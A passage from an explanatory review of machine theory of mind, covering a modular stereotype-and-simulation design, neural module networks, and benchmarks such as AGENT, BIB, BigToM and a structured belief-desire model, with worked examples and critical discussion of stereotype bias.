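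Personality traits are at the top of the hierarchy because they change least. Each level sets the starting probabilities for the level below. Suppose someone finds a wallet. If the observer takes this person to be honest, it starts with a high probability that they intend to go to the police, and so expects them to walk that way. If they do something else, the error passes back up and changes the probabilities at the higher levels. Cuzzolin and Morelli use Bayes' rule to illustrate this, but they don't commit to it.

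The machine first guesses someone's traits from a stereotype. For instance, it recognises a frail elderly person, retrieves the layout for that class and runs it to predict what the person will do. The layout receives a reward if the prediction is accurate and a penalty if it is not. The machine's only action is to choose a layout, so it can learn without interacting with anyone, unlike the agents in Overcooked.

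### Modules that answer questions about pictures

The idea of assembling a network on demand comes from software that answers questions about images. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) noticed that such questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding the dog. They built a module for each small task and connected different modules for each question.

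Their modules come in five types:

- An attend module marks where something is, by producing a heat map with high values over the dog, for example.
- A re-attend module shifts a heat map, for instance upwards to represent "above".
- A combine module merges two heat maps.
- A classify module uses a heat map and the picture to name something, such as a colour.
- A measure module uses only a heat map, to count things or to answer yes or no.

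To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one attend module finds the red shapes and another finds the circles. A re-attend module moves the circles' heat map upwards, a combine module keeps the places where the two maps overlap, and a measure module checks whether anything is left. A program called a parser analyses the question's grammar, and fixed rules turn that analysis into connections between the modules.

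All the modules train together on pictures, questions and correct answers. The "dog" module learns to find dogs without being programmed to, because every question about dogs uses it and finding dogs reduces the errors on all of them.

Andreas and colleagues first tested the system on yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes. It answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. They then removed the longest questions, which need six modules, from the training data, and the system still answered 89.7% of them correctly. This is the strongest evidence for the modular proposal in the borrowed work, because the system handled longer combinations than it had been trained on.

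Modules helped much less with real photographs. On their own they scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. The full system, which added a network that reads the whole question, scored 54.8%, about one point more than a conventional network given both picture and question. Many questions about the photographs were simple, so there was little need to combine modules. Recognition was also harder for each module in photographs, and a module that had to recognise anger in people on a real street would face the same difficulty.

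### Learning which layout to use

With fixed rules, a mistake by the parser produces a bad layout, and the system can't learn to avoid it. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, therefore made the choice of layout learnable. The parser's analysis now yields several candidates for each question. A small network gives each candidate layout z a score, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities p(z). The system picks a layout at random according to these probabilities, assembles it and runs it. Ordinary training can improve the modules, because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the answer. It can't improve the choice of layout in this way, because the system uses either one layout or another and nothing in between. Andreas and colleagues treated the choice as an action and trained it with a policy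 gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy directly:

change in θ ∝ r × ∇ log p(z)

Here θ is the weights of the scoring network and r is the reward. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log p(z) makes the chosen layout more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assembled network gave to the correct answer. The paper's text describes it as the negative logarithm, but its equation uses the logarithm itself, which favours accurate layouts. The reward is never above zero, so every layout the system tries becomes a little less likely. The probability of accurate layouts falls less each time, so over many questions they become more likely than inaccurate ones.

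Learning the layout raised accuracy on the photographs from 58.7% to 59.4%. It helped more with geography questions, where accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3%, and from 35.7% to 42.9% in a version that distinguished "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?". The geography figures are rough because the set had only 263 examples. Choosing a layout was also easy, because the parser had narrowed the options to a few simple candidates. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes a later version in which a layout policy predicts the structure of the computation from the question, and reinforcement learning trains the policy and the modules together.

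### Networks that link one event to another

Modules that model minds would have to pass each other something like "she is angry, so she probably wants to hurt him", rather than the heat maps that modules for pictures exchange. As a way to do this, Cuzzolin and colleagues cited *Probabilistic Reasoning via Deep Learning*, in which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016) trained networks to estimate the probability of one event given another, P(E₂ | E₁). The network represents each event by an embedding. It passes the embedding of E₁ through two layers, compares the result with the embedding of E₂, and produces a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on true pairs, such as "hungry" causing "eat", and on false pairs made by swapping in a random effect, such as "hungry" causing "talk".

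The true pairs came from a program that searched news, novels and other writing for sentences in which words like "because" and "if" connect common verbs and adjectives. From "Tom was arrested because Tom robbed the man", it recorded that robbing leads to being arrested. It collected roughly a quarter of a million pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the networks on questions that require common sense about causes. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", the reader has to decide who was upset. The network scored an upset person yelling at 0.93 and an upset person being yelled at at 0.88, so it correctly chose Jim. When Jim comforted Kevin instead, the scores were 0.03 for comforting and 0.57 for being comforted, so it chose Kevin. The better of two versions answered 43 of 70 questions correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the result is weak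 evidence that the network had learned much about causes.

The same type of network did better at judging whether statements from a database of everyday knowledge were true. It judged 86.1% of them correctly in a test where half were true. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.1%, for statements about what someone or something desires, which is a drawback for a design made of mental states such as desires.

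A module for simulating behaviour would also need probabilities that match how often things happen, but these outputs measure how much a pair resembles the true pairs in the training data rather than the random ones. A different mixture of true and false pairs would change them. An output of 0.93 can't mean that 93% of upset people yell, especially if 88% of them also get yelled at.

### Stairs or lift?

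In the 2020 paper's hallway example, a frail elderly person will probably take the lift and a healthy young adult may take the stairs. Neither Cuzzolin and colleagues nor Cuzzolin and Morelli give equations for how the modules would produce these predictions. The formalisation below is therefore only an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the observer has four modules and two layouts. The effort layout connects a module for whether someone thinks the stairs would be hard with a module for what people do if they think so. The probability of thinking so is 0.9 for a frail person and 0.1 for a young one. Someone who thinks the stairs would be hard takes the lift with probability 0.9, and anyone else with probability 0.4. For the frail person, the effort layout gives

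P(lift) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

The hurry layout connects a module for whether someone wants to arrive quickly with a module for what hurried people do. The probability of being in a hurry is 0.5 for the frail person and 0.75 for the young one. People in a hurry take the lift with probability 0.2, because they don't want to wait for it, and others take it with probability 0.6.

| Layout | Frail person takes the lift | Young person takes the lift |
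|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Hurry | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The observer doesn't yet know which layout suits frail people, so both have a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. It happens to pick the effort layout and predicts the lift. The person takes the lift, and the layout earns a reward of 1. With two layouts and a step size of 1, the policy gradient adds r × (1 − p) to the score of the chosen layout and subtracts r × p′ from the other, where p and p′ are their current probabilities. The scores become 0.5 and −0.5, so the probability of using the effort layout for the next frail person is

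exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)) = 0.73

If the person had taken the stairs, the reward would have been −1 and the probability would have dropped to 0.27. The modules stay the same in both cases, and only the preference between layouts changes.

The example also shows that the form of the reward matters. Suppose the young person takes the stairs. The effort layout gave the stairs a probability of 0.55 and the hurry layout gave them 0.70. Both are above one half, so either layout would earn a reward of 1, and the observer could not learn that the hurry layout predicts better. The logarithmic reward from the question-answering system would be higher for the hurry layout (−0.36) than for the effort layout (−0.60). Cuzzolin and Morelli say only that accurate layouts should earn rewards and inaccurate ones penalties, which fits either rule.

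The calculation requires information about what people do both when they think the stairs are hard and when they don't, which is more than the networks of Liu and colleagues provide. It also assumes that frailty affects the choice only through this belief. A frail person may take the lift for another reason, such as a companion pressing the button, and a chain of pairwise links would miss this unless the layout included another path.

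### A simulation of oneself

When a person belongs to no known class, the observer has no layout to call up. Cuzzolin and Morelli therefore want it to run a simulation of itself alongside the stereotype, in line with simulation theory. People, they suggest, do this by recalling a similar situation or building an imaginary one from familiar elements, much as they do when they remember the past or imagine the future. A simple way to combine the two predictions would be

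P(action) = w × P(action, from the self) + (1 − w) × P(action, from the stereotype)

where w is between 0 and 1. Cuzzolin and Morelli want the self to count for more when the observer knows little about the other person, and also when the other person is similar to the observer.

These two rules conflict when the observer meets a stranger who is very unlike it. The weight on the self should go up because the observer knows little about the stranger, but down because the two are so different. In the paper's psychological section, stereotypes get more weight when somebody is "unfamiliar and different", while in the section on implementation, the self gets more weight when somebody resembles no known stereotype. An engineer would have to resolve this conflict, perhaps by letting the system learn the weight w from its errors.

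A machine's "self" is also less useful than a person's for predicting what people will do. A delivery robot on wheels always takes the lift, so its simulation of itself gives the lift a probability of 1. If w is 0.2, the predicted probability that the young person takes the lift under the hurry layout rises from 0.30 to 0.44, which is less accurate if young people mostly take the stairs. For a complete stranger, with w close to 1, the predicted probability of the lift would also be close to 1. Like Self Other-Modeling, the method needs the two minds to be alike, and a robot has little in common with a pedestrian.

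### Where would the modules get their meaning?

Cuzzolin and Morelli suggest training the modules one by one on "general experience", then learning how to connect them. To train the module for "angry people tend to want to hurt someone", a developer would need examples of angry people, with a record of what they want. Text could supply some, as it did for Liu and colleagues, but people write about anger mostly when it has consequences. A module trained on news and novels would probably overestimate how often anger leads to violence.

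Experts could label recordings of behaviour. In 2020, Cuzzolin and colleagues thought researchers would need such labels to test a system, and expected labelling to take a great deal of time. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) is more sceptical about using them for training, because in realistic situations nobody has the correct labels, and they may not even exist. Cuzzolin would instead train the system on the difference between predicted and observed behaviour.

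That removes the need for labels but leaves unclear what each module represents. The module for "dog" learned to find dogs because the system used it when a question contained the word "dog". Nothing in a street scene plays that role for anger. If the only feedback is whether someone took the lift, a module that its designer calls "thinks the stairs would be hard" could just as well come to represent having a suitcase. Two modules could even reverse their meanings together without changing the predictions. The first would then represent finding the stairs easy, and the second would send people who find them easy to the lift. This is a small version of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for rewards and planners, and dividing a network into modules doesn't remove it.

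A mixture of methods might work. A developer could start with modules trained on text or labels, then adjust them to fit observed behaviour while checking that their outputs still mean roughly the same thing. Language gives further clues, because people sometimes explain why they did something.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose the observer predicts with a probability of 0.85 that the frail person will take the lift, and the person takes the stairs. The observer may have been wrong that this person found the stairs hard, been wrong about what people do when they find stairs hard, or chosen the wrong layout. A single reward for the whole simulation can't be used to tell which of these errors occurred.

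Within a layout, ordinary training corrects each number according to how strongly it affects the result. In the hallway example, lowering the 0.9 for "takes the lift if the stairs seem hard" by 0.01 lowers the prediction by 0.009, while the same change to the 0.9 for "frail people find the stairs hard" lowers it by only 0.005. Training would therefore mostly correct the link between belief and action, even if the prediction was wrong because the person was fitter than they looked.

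Sharing modules can correct this over time. If the same link is also used in predictions about people with suitcases, and those predictions are good, training on their errors will reverse the change. Andreas and colleagues relied on this effect and had more than 200,000 pictures to train on. Even so, some of their weights received many more updates than others, so they needed a training method that sets a separate step size for each weight. A module for a rare state, such as panic, would receive few updates.

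Freezing the modules avoids these errors but creates others, because the choice of layout then has to make up for any faults in the modules. Cuzzolin and Morelli also mention adjusting the modules to fit one stereotype. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this could make the modules worse at what they had already learned. They took a network trained on 13 kinds of everyday relation and retrained all its weights on a new one, what causes someone to desire something. Accuracy on the original relations fell from 85.6% to 75.5%. A second design feeds a short code for the relation into every layer. Its accuracy on the original relations fell much less, from 85.9% to 82.0%, while its accuracy on the new relation rose from 77.9% to 90.8%. When they changed only the code and froze the rest, accuracy on the original relations did not fall. So a machine might do better to keep its modules fixed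 and learn a short code for each stereotype, which would make it rather like ToMnet.

### How many layouts are there?

If any module may send its output to any other, and loops are allowed, n modules have n × (n − 1) possible connections, each of which may be present or absent. Five modules allow 2²⁰ layouts, or about a million. Ten allow 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Most of these layouts would be useless, but the observer would have to find out which ones.

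The question-answering systems avoided this problem because the question describes the computation. In the 2015 system, layouts for the photographs had at most four modules, although its 1,995 specific modules appeared in 66,549 different layouts. A stereotype gives much less guidance than a question. We can't tell from "frail elderly person" whether effort, hurry or a wish for company matters in this hallway. An elderly construction worker also belongs to two classes with different layouts.

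Each person who walks past provides only one reward, for the layout that the observer happened to choose. The observer could learn more from each person by running every candidate layout and comparing the predictions with what the person did, which requires no further experience. This would work with two layouts or twenty, and the observer would no longer need to choose one at random. With millions of layouts, it would need help from a designer or from earlier learning.

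Cuzzolin and colleagues expected to need a lot of data, though less than ToMnet, which they had criticised for needing so many examples. They proposed to start with driving, where people's intentions are limited to a few options, such as turning right or stopping, which would keep the layouts small. They also hoped that knowledge would transfer between tasks, as when a driver expects certain behaviour from children after playing with nephews and nieces. The result with six-module questions gives some reason to hope for transfer to new combinations of the same modules, but it doesn't show that knowledge gained from playing with children would transfer to driving.

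### When the stereotype is wrong

Cuzzolin and Morelli argue that stereotypes make predictions about strangers quicker and more accurate by narrowing the possibilities, but their own examples show the danger of relying on them. In one, an onlooker who sees a man with a knife in a shop takes him for a butcher if he wears a white uniform and hat, but for a terrorist if he has a black tunic and a long beard. They also cite a 1980 experiment in which people judged behaviour as more threatening when the person doing it was black.

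They present this experiment as evidence that stereotypes influence which intentions people attribute to others. It is also evidence that these attributions are unreliable, since skin colour alone changed them. A machine that learned from people's judgments would learn this bias too. The terrorist example also doesn't account for how rare terrorists are. If one shopper in ten million plans an attack, and the man's appearance made him ten times more likely to be planning one, the chance would still be only one in a million.

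Reward for accurate predictions should correct some false stereotypes, because people who don't fit them cause prediction errors. But Cuzzolin and Morelli want these corrections to be slow at the top of the hierarchy, so that one exception doesn't destroy a useful generalisation. Suppose an observer expects 90% of frail people to take the lift when only 60% do, and each observation moves the estimate by 1% of the error. After 100 people, the observer will still expect about 71%. A faster rate would correct the mistake sooner but make the estimate fluctuate more with each new person.

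Some errors would go uncorrected. The man in the tunic pays and leaves, as most people do whatever they are thinking, so his behaviour hardly tests the observer's belief about his intentions. An observer who hurries away, as Cuzzolin and Morelli suggest, won't even see him pay. Acting on an accurate prediction can also be unfair. A machine might correctly predict that people from a certain neighbourhood miss more appointments on average, but a clinic that gave them fewer appointments for that reason would be punishing individuals for their neighbourhood's average.

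Cuzzolin and Morelli acknowledge that stereotypes can mislead. They would let the observer give more weight to evidence about the individual when it matters, for instance in a job interview, where an employer should suppress first impressions. They regard driving as a simpler task for which general rules are usually enough. But a driver's mistakes can be fatal, so a car should also take the particular pedestrian into account, at least when there is time. The design could do this by starting from the stereotype and making it count for less as evidence about the person comes in, like the prior in Bayesian theory of mind.

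### Evidence from the brain

Cuzzolin and colleagues wanted their design to imitate how the human mind works, so they supported it with findings about the brain. In 2020 they pointed to mirror neurons, which are active both when someone performs an action and when they see another person perform it. These seemed to support simulation theory, because the brain appears to use the same neurons for both. They also cited evidence that two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond differently to oneself and to others.

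Cuzzolin and Morelli added several findings in 2026, with an interpretation for each:

| Finding | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| The superior temporal sulcus, which helps to recognise actions, is more active when an action is hard to predict | An error passes up the hierarchy |
| The temporo-parietal junction is more active when someone's actions don't fit their likely beliefs and desires | The same happens at the level of mental states |
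| The temporo-parietal junction is also more active when someone turns out to think differently from what a stereotype suggests | Stereotypes supply the first guess |
| The lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex responds to oneself and similar people, the upper part to people who are different | The lower part simulates the self, and the upper part handles stereotypes |

The first three findings suggest that the brain compares what people do with what it expected. That fits the hierarchy, but it also fits almost any system that learns from its errors, including ToMnet. The last finding is closer to the proposal because it suggests separate processes for similar and dissimilar people. Cuzzolin and Morelli go further and suppose that the upper part contains a subregion for each class of people. Current brain scans may be unable to show these subregions, in which case nobody can yet test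 the idea.

The central idea is that a system builds different simulations by reconnecting the same modules. None of these findings concerns that idea, but a meta-analysis by Schurz and colleagues, which Langley and colleagues describe, is more relevant. It compared brain activity across several types of task and found that the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction were active in all of them, while other regions were active only in some. This looks a little like shared modules in different layouts, though Langley and colleagues take it as support for a more holistic approach. The meta-analysis shows which regions are active, but it doesn't show what they calculate or whether reward has taught them to work together.

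By June 2026, Cuzzolin had conceded that neuroscience can provide useful evidence but can't yet strongly inform the design of a machine theory of mind. The paper cites brain-stimulation studies which suggest that mirror-neuron areas help distinguish simple features of an action, such as the type of grip, but don't help interpret its purpose. It also notes that researchers still disagree on whether the brain has any structures specialised for theory of mind. These points considerably weaken the 2020 argument. Yet the paper later uses mirror neurons as evidence for simulation, and says there is substantial evidence that the brain assembles theory of mind from basic building blocks.

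### A definition and eight principles

The June paper steps back from the modular design and asks what any machine theory of mind should do. Cuzzolin defines it as the problem of continually learning a mapping f from agents to models, where each model m maps environments to "insights":

f: 2^A → M

m: E → O

A is the set of all agents, and 2^A is the set of all possible classes of agents. M is the set of possible models, E the set of environments and O the set of possible insights, which include beliefs, emotions, intentions and future actions. In the hallway example, f would take the class "frail elderly people" and return a model, the effort layout. Given the hallway, that model would return two insights, that this person probably thinks the stairs would be hard and that they will probably take the lift. f changes as the observer learns. A class may have only one member, so the definition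 covers a close friend as well as a stereotype.

ToMnet also fits the definition, with the character net as f. But a program that sorts pedestrians by speed and predicts their paths from past motion fits it too, because an insight can be a future action and the definition doesn't require mental states. According to the 2020 paper, this kind of system would fail near the ice cream van. The definition is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't separate theory of mind from other ways of predicting behaviour.

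The paper's eight principles are more demanding:

1. The system keeps updating its models from experience.
2. When it has no evidence about someone, it uses its own thinking to simulate them.
3. It learns both by observing and by interacting.
4. It combines simulation with forming and testing hypotheses.
5. It looks for new evidence when it is unsure.
6. It can handle higher-order attributions, such as what Mary thinks Steve wants.
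7. It produces many kinds of insight, not just one.
8. It takes account of the uncertainty that comes from never seeing mental states directly.

The modular design clearly follows the first two. It partly follows the third, because comparing predictions with behaviour is learning by observation, which the June paper counts as supervised learning. That paper defines reinforcement learning as improving one's models through the results of one's own actions, which the May design barely covers. The May design also doesn't explain how the observer would seek evidence, for example by asking the person in the hallway whether to hold the lift.

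The list of principles describes what people do more than what every machine needs, and some of the principles are open to question. As the delivery robot example shows, simulating oneself can be a poor way to start, and an average over everyone the robot has met might work better. Higher-order attributions are useful in negotiations but hardly necessary for predicting who will take the lift.

To find a good simulation, Cuzzolin favours continual neural architecture search, in which a program keeps redesigning a network as it learns. A full search takes a great deal of computation, so Cuzzolin suggests restricting it, for instance to ways of connecting ready-made modules. The modular proposal thus becomes a special case of a broader method. The June paper also considers replacing the hierarchy of mental states with a more general network of connections, since an observer may want to ask about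 any state.

Cuzzolin and Morelli left implementing and testing their model to future work and promised a technical paper with more details. The June paper doesn't report an implementation either, and says that turning its general scheme into working systems will take much more work.

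## Do models with built-in beliefs and desires do better than models that only learn from data?

When Cuzzolin and colleagues proposed their modular design in 2020, they wrote that there was no benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for an algorithm's theory of mind. They were probably thinking of video, because sets of written questions already existed. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) list one from 2018 and another from 2019. In June 2026, Cuzzolin surveyed more than 35 benchmarks and datasets, most of them text-based and aimed at language models.

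### What a test can score

Predicted behaviour is the easiest thing to score, because a camera can record what people did. Cuzzolin and colleagues suggested the usual measures, precision and recall. Suppose a car's software predicts that eight children will run into the road, and ten do, including six of those eight. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. These scores don't measure whether a model has identified people's reasons, so all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of the student's lunch would get perfect scores.

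A stricter test compares the mental states that the observer attributes to an agent with the agent's real ones. This requires someone who knows the real ones, such as the programmer of a simulated agent or the author of a story. Real people can report what they want or believe, but they may be mistaken or lie. An observer may also identify a belief correctly and still fail to predict what the person will do because of it.

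Cuzzolin and colleagues' other suggested measure is agreement with human guesses. Baker and colleagues had already used it to compare inverse planning against visible cues. It suits a machine that has to meet people's expectations, but a model also scores higher when it copies their mistakes.

### Tests borrowed from infants

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them an event several times, change something and measure how long the infants look. Infants tend to look longer at an outcome they did not expect. Two benchmarks from 2021 adapted these experiments to test machines. Each test shows a machine an agent's past behaviour and then two endings, one of which doesn't fit that behaviour. The machine passes if it gives the ill-fitting ending the higher surprise score, so guessing would be right half the time.

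Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 8,400 animations in which a ball, cone or cube moves among walls, ramps and gaps. The tests cover four ideas:

- An agent that went for one of two objects will go for it again, even if the objects have swapped sides.
- An agent takes an efficient path, so it stops jumping once the wall has gone.
- If an agent jumps while it is behind a screen, the screen probably hides an obstacle.
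- An agent that makes more effort for one object than for another prefers the first.

The study compared two systems, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G. BIPaCK combines inverse planning with physics. It rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, tries out different values for how much the agent wants each object and how much it minds effort, and plans a path for each combination. Its surprise score is the average distance between the planned paths and the real one. ToMnet-G is a ToMnet adapted to take in a list of objects and obstacles.

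The table shows the share of pairs each system got right. For the middle column, the researchers trained a separate model on each scenario with one variant left out. For the last column, they trained on three scenarios and tested on the fourth.

| | Trained on every kind of test | One variant left out | Whole scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPaCK | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| ToMnet-G | 90% | 65% | 71% |
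| One human rater | 91% | | |

ToMnet-G nearly matched people on average when it had trained on every kind of test, but it got only 57% right in the simplest preference test, where both objects are equally easy to reach. It got 100% right when a hard obstacle stood in front of the less popular object. Shu and colleagues point out that the agent always moves away from the obstacle in those scenes, so an observer can predict its path without knowing what it likes.

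Another variant tests whether the observer treats walls as solid. When its training left out this variant, ToMnet-G got 5% right, because it almost always gave the higher surprise score to the agent that didn't pass through the wall.

The comparison was uneven, though, because BIPaCK started with a physics simulator, a planner and the assumption that agents want objects, while ToMnet-G had only 1,920 training trials, a tiny fraction of what the original ToMnet had. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their data alone will not work. Both systems also received the exact position of everything in the scene, which a street camera would not provide.

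### The nearest object

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses flat scenes viewed from above, in which simple shapes move through mazes. Each test shows an agent making eight trips and then a ninth. The researchers tried three neural networks modelled on ToMnet, two that predict the agent's next action and one that predicts the next frame of the video. The networks trained on 28,000 episodes that the researchers deliberately made different from the tests. For example, some training episodes might show an agent finding its way to a single object, and others an agent choosing between two objects right beside it. The test then required the networks to handle both at once.

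A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) applied inverse planning to the same tests in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

| What the observer should expect | Neural networks (lowest to highest) | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants an object, not a location | 26.3–48.3% | 99.7% |
| Another agent may want something else | 48.2–50.3% | 99.2% |
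| The agent settles for the other object if its favourite is walled in | 74.0–81.6% | 99.7% |
| The agent moves efficiently, if it did so before | 82.5–88.8% | 96.0% |
| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier is in the way | 67.0–79.9% | 98.5% |

In about 70% of the preference tests, two of the networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen the previous eight times. The third did worse than chance because it had learned the location the agent usually went to instead of the object it chose. All three were good at predicting short paths. But the two that favoured the nearer object also predicted short paths for agents that had wandered for no reason, whereas infants seem to form no expectation about such agents.

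The Bayesian model learns about each agent separately. Suppose it begins as if the agent had already chosen each of two objects once. After eight trips to the blue object, the probability of blue is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. If the agent then heads for red, the probability that red is the goal jumps from 10% to nearly 100%, a shift of about 90 points. A ninth trip to blue would cause a shift of only about 10 points. For a new agent, the model starts at 50%, so either choice causes the same moderate shift. The model also estimates β, the number in the softmax rule that sets how strictly an agent follows its interests, separately for each agent, so it gives detours a higher probability for an agent that keeps making them.

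These scores partly reflect how closely the model fits the tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew the five tests when they designed it, and they included a rule that removes unreachable objects from an agent's options, which is the subject of the third test. They also built in knowledge of how keys and locks work. The model received the positions of objects directly, while the networks worked from images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that such models take more engineering, and that the work grows as scenes become more realistic.

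Both benchmarks test what agents want and how they get it, not false beliefs, and Gandhi and colleagues call this only one potential component of theory of mind. On these benchmarks, models with built-in structure do better, especially when the test differs from the training. A network might still be able to learn the same structure from more varied data.

### A network with places for beliefs and desires

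*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its model is a neural network that learns from examples, but the researchers decided in advance which of its numbers stand for desires and which for beliefs. The model resembles one layout from the modular proposal, with the connections already chosen.

The agents are simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places, four for each of six kinds of desire: going to class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. Every agent has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes to be closed. All the places are open, so every belief on that list is false. For each trip, the simulator picks a kind of desire and then a matching place that the agent believes is open. The agent walks there by nearly the shortest route. The observer sees part of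 the route and some of the agent's earlier trips, and has to predict the destination.

One part of the network turns ten earlier trips into 24 numbers for how much the agent likes each place (d). Another compares those trips with five recent ones and gives, for each place, the probability that the agent believes it is open (b). If somebody often went to a café and has stopped, they may think it has closed. A third part summarises the current route (z). The goal predictor then calculates

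P(destination) = g(d, b, z)

The model's only information about the agent's earlier trips is a set of 48 numbers with fixed meanings, which is why the researchers call the model a bottleneck.

The meanings stay fixed because the simulator supplies the true answers during training:

error = error on destination + error on desires + 5 × error on beliefs

The network learned from 2,040 trips by agents whose mental states were known and labelled. Nobody has such labels for real pedestrians, but after training, the model works from movements alone.

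The table shows how often each model named the right destination after half the route. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

| Model | Familiar agents | New agents | New agents with new false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the place the agent visits most | 12.3% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Network with the current route only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| Network with route and history | 31.5% | 28.8% | 28.3% |
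| The same, also trained to name beliefs and desires | 31.5% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Structured model | 36.3% | 36.1% | 38.0% |
| Inverse planning that knows how agents choose routes | 34.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% |

The fourth model is the most informative comparison because it has the same training labels as the structured model, but its goal predictor reads the history directly. The labels alone hardly helped it at this point on the route, so the structured model's lead seems to come from having to infer beliefs and desires from the history and use them to predict the goal. Once the whole route is visible, inverse planning does far better, with 94.2% against 55.9% in the hardest setting, because it has a built-in assumption that agents take short routes, which the networks have to learn.

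However, the fourth model did better in a second comparison in the same paper, which used five training runs instead of three. It averaged 25.3%, while the structured model averaged 19.6%. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, both models scored about 30%. All these scores are lower than in the main comparison, so the two experiments probably differ in more than the number of runs. Doering and colleagues conclude that the structured model is competitive, but they don't claim that it always predicts best.

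Representing beliefs did not improve the model's predictions, as a version without the belief part scored within one percentage point of the full model. A version without the desire part did much worse, but it also had no access to the ten earlier trips, so its lower score shows the value of that history more than the value of calling it desire.

The belief estimates were poor. They were right for 76.1% of places, but only 13.5% of the entries in the test data are "closed", so always answering "open" would be right about 86% of the time. The network's F1 score for finding places believed closed was 0.39, compared with 0.24 for calling every place closed. Its score rose to 0.52 when the data contained more false beliefs, which Doering and colleagues take as a sign that false beliefs had been too rare to learn from. But calling every place closed would score 0.46 on that data, so the network's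 lead over this baseline shrank from 0.15 to 0.06.

### Changing a belief by hand

The researchers give a different reason for the bottleneck. It lets a user change one of the 48 numbers and see, for example, what the model predicts a person would do if they thought the library was closed. The fourth model's goal predictor has no such number as input.

Changing an agent's inferred desires worked well. Halfway along the route, the researchers replaced them with desires typical of another kind of trip, such as food instead of class. The predicted probability of destinations of the new kind rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points when the replacement contained only that kind of desire.

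They then marked the agent's actual destination as closed. The predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have dropped to zero, because an agent in the simulator never heads for a place it believes to be closed. When the researchers averaged the results for each agent, only the drop for new agents was clearly distinguishable from chance. The goal predictor had probably learned to give the belief estimates little weight because they were so often wrong, and the half-finished route still pointed to the old destination.

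Doering and colleagues also made the same changes inside the simulator and let it pick a new destination. Although the model could be used to ask questions about beliefs, its predictions were often wrong. Its first choice matched the simulator's in 6–22% of cases, and its top five included the simulator's choice in 33–47%, compared with about 21% for five places picked at random.

Studying real pedestrians would require substitutes for the labels. The paper suggests using the places someone visits as evidence of their desires. For beliefs, it suggests using disruptions announced at a known time, since people who change their route only after the announcement show roughly when they learned of the disruption. These clues might work for a crowd but reveal little about any one person.

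### Language models on false-belief tests

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learned mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and their designers did not build in a place to store beliefs. The models still began to do well on written versions of the Sally-Anne test. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared them with people on a set of tests that covered irony, indirect requests and social blunders.

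The benchmark BigToM shows which parts of the task were hard for models of that period. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A colleague swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap and in the other she doesn't. The model has to choose between two answers, about what Noor believes, about what she will do, or about what she must have believed given what she did. Zhu and colleagues list these scores, with the version where the character sees the change first and the false-belief version second:

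| Model | Belief, from what she saw | Action, from what she saw | Belief, from what she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% / 69% | 97% / 19% | 55% / 45% |
| GPT-4 | 99% / 98% | 98% / 81% | 86% / 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% / 33% | 92% / 30% | 91% / 22% |
| Mistral-7B, activity altered | 85% / 66% | 88% / 41% | 61% / 44% |

GPT-3.5 usually stated a character's false belief correctly but then predicted that the character would act on the truth, much as three-year-olds do. GPT-4 mostly avoided this mistake, but it did no better than chance at inferring a false belief from an action, which is the kind of inference inverse planning is designed for.

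Models that had succeeded also failed after trivial changes to the story, in experiments by Tomer Ullman that Cuzzolin cites. For example, a change might make Sally's basket and Anne's box transparent, so that Sally can see where the marble is when she comes back. A model that has learned the usual ending of such stories will still predict that she looks in the basket. On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change from scene to scene, ten models scored 44.7% below people on average.

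### Is there a belief inside?

Zhu and colleagues looked for beliefs in the activity of Mistral-7B, a fairly small model. They gave it Noor's story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then trained linear probes on its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was true. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most were useless for predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time.

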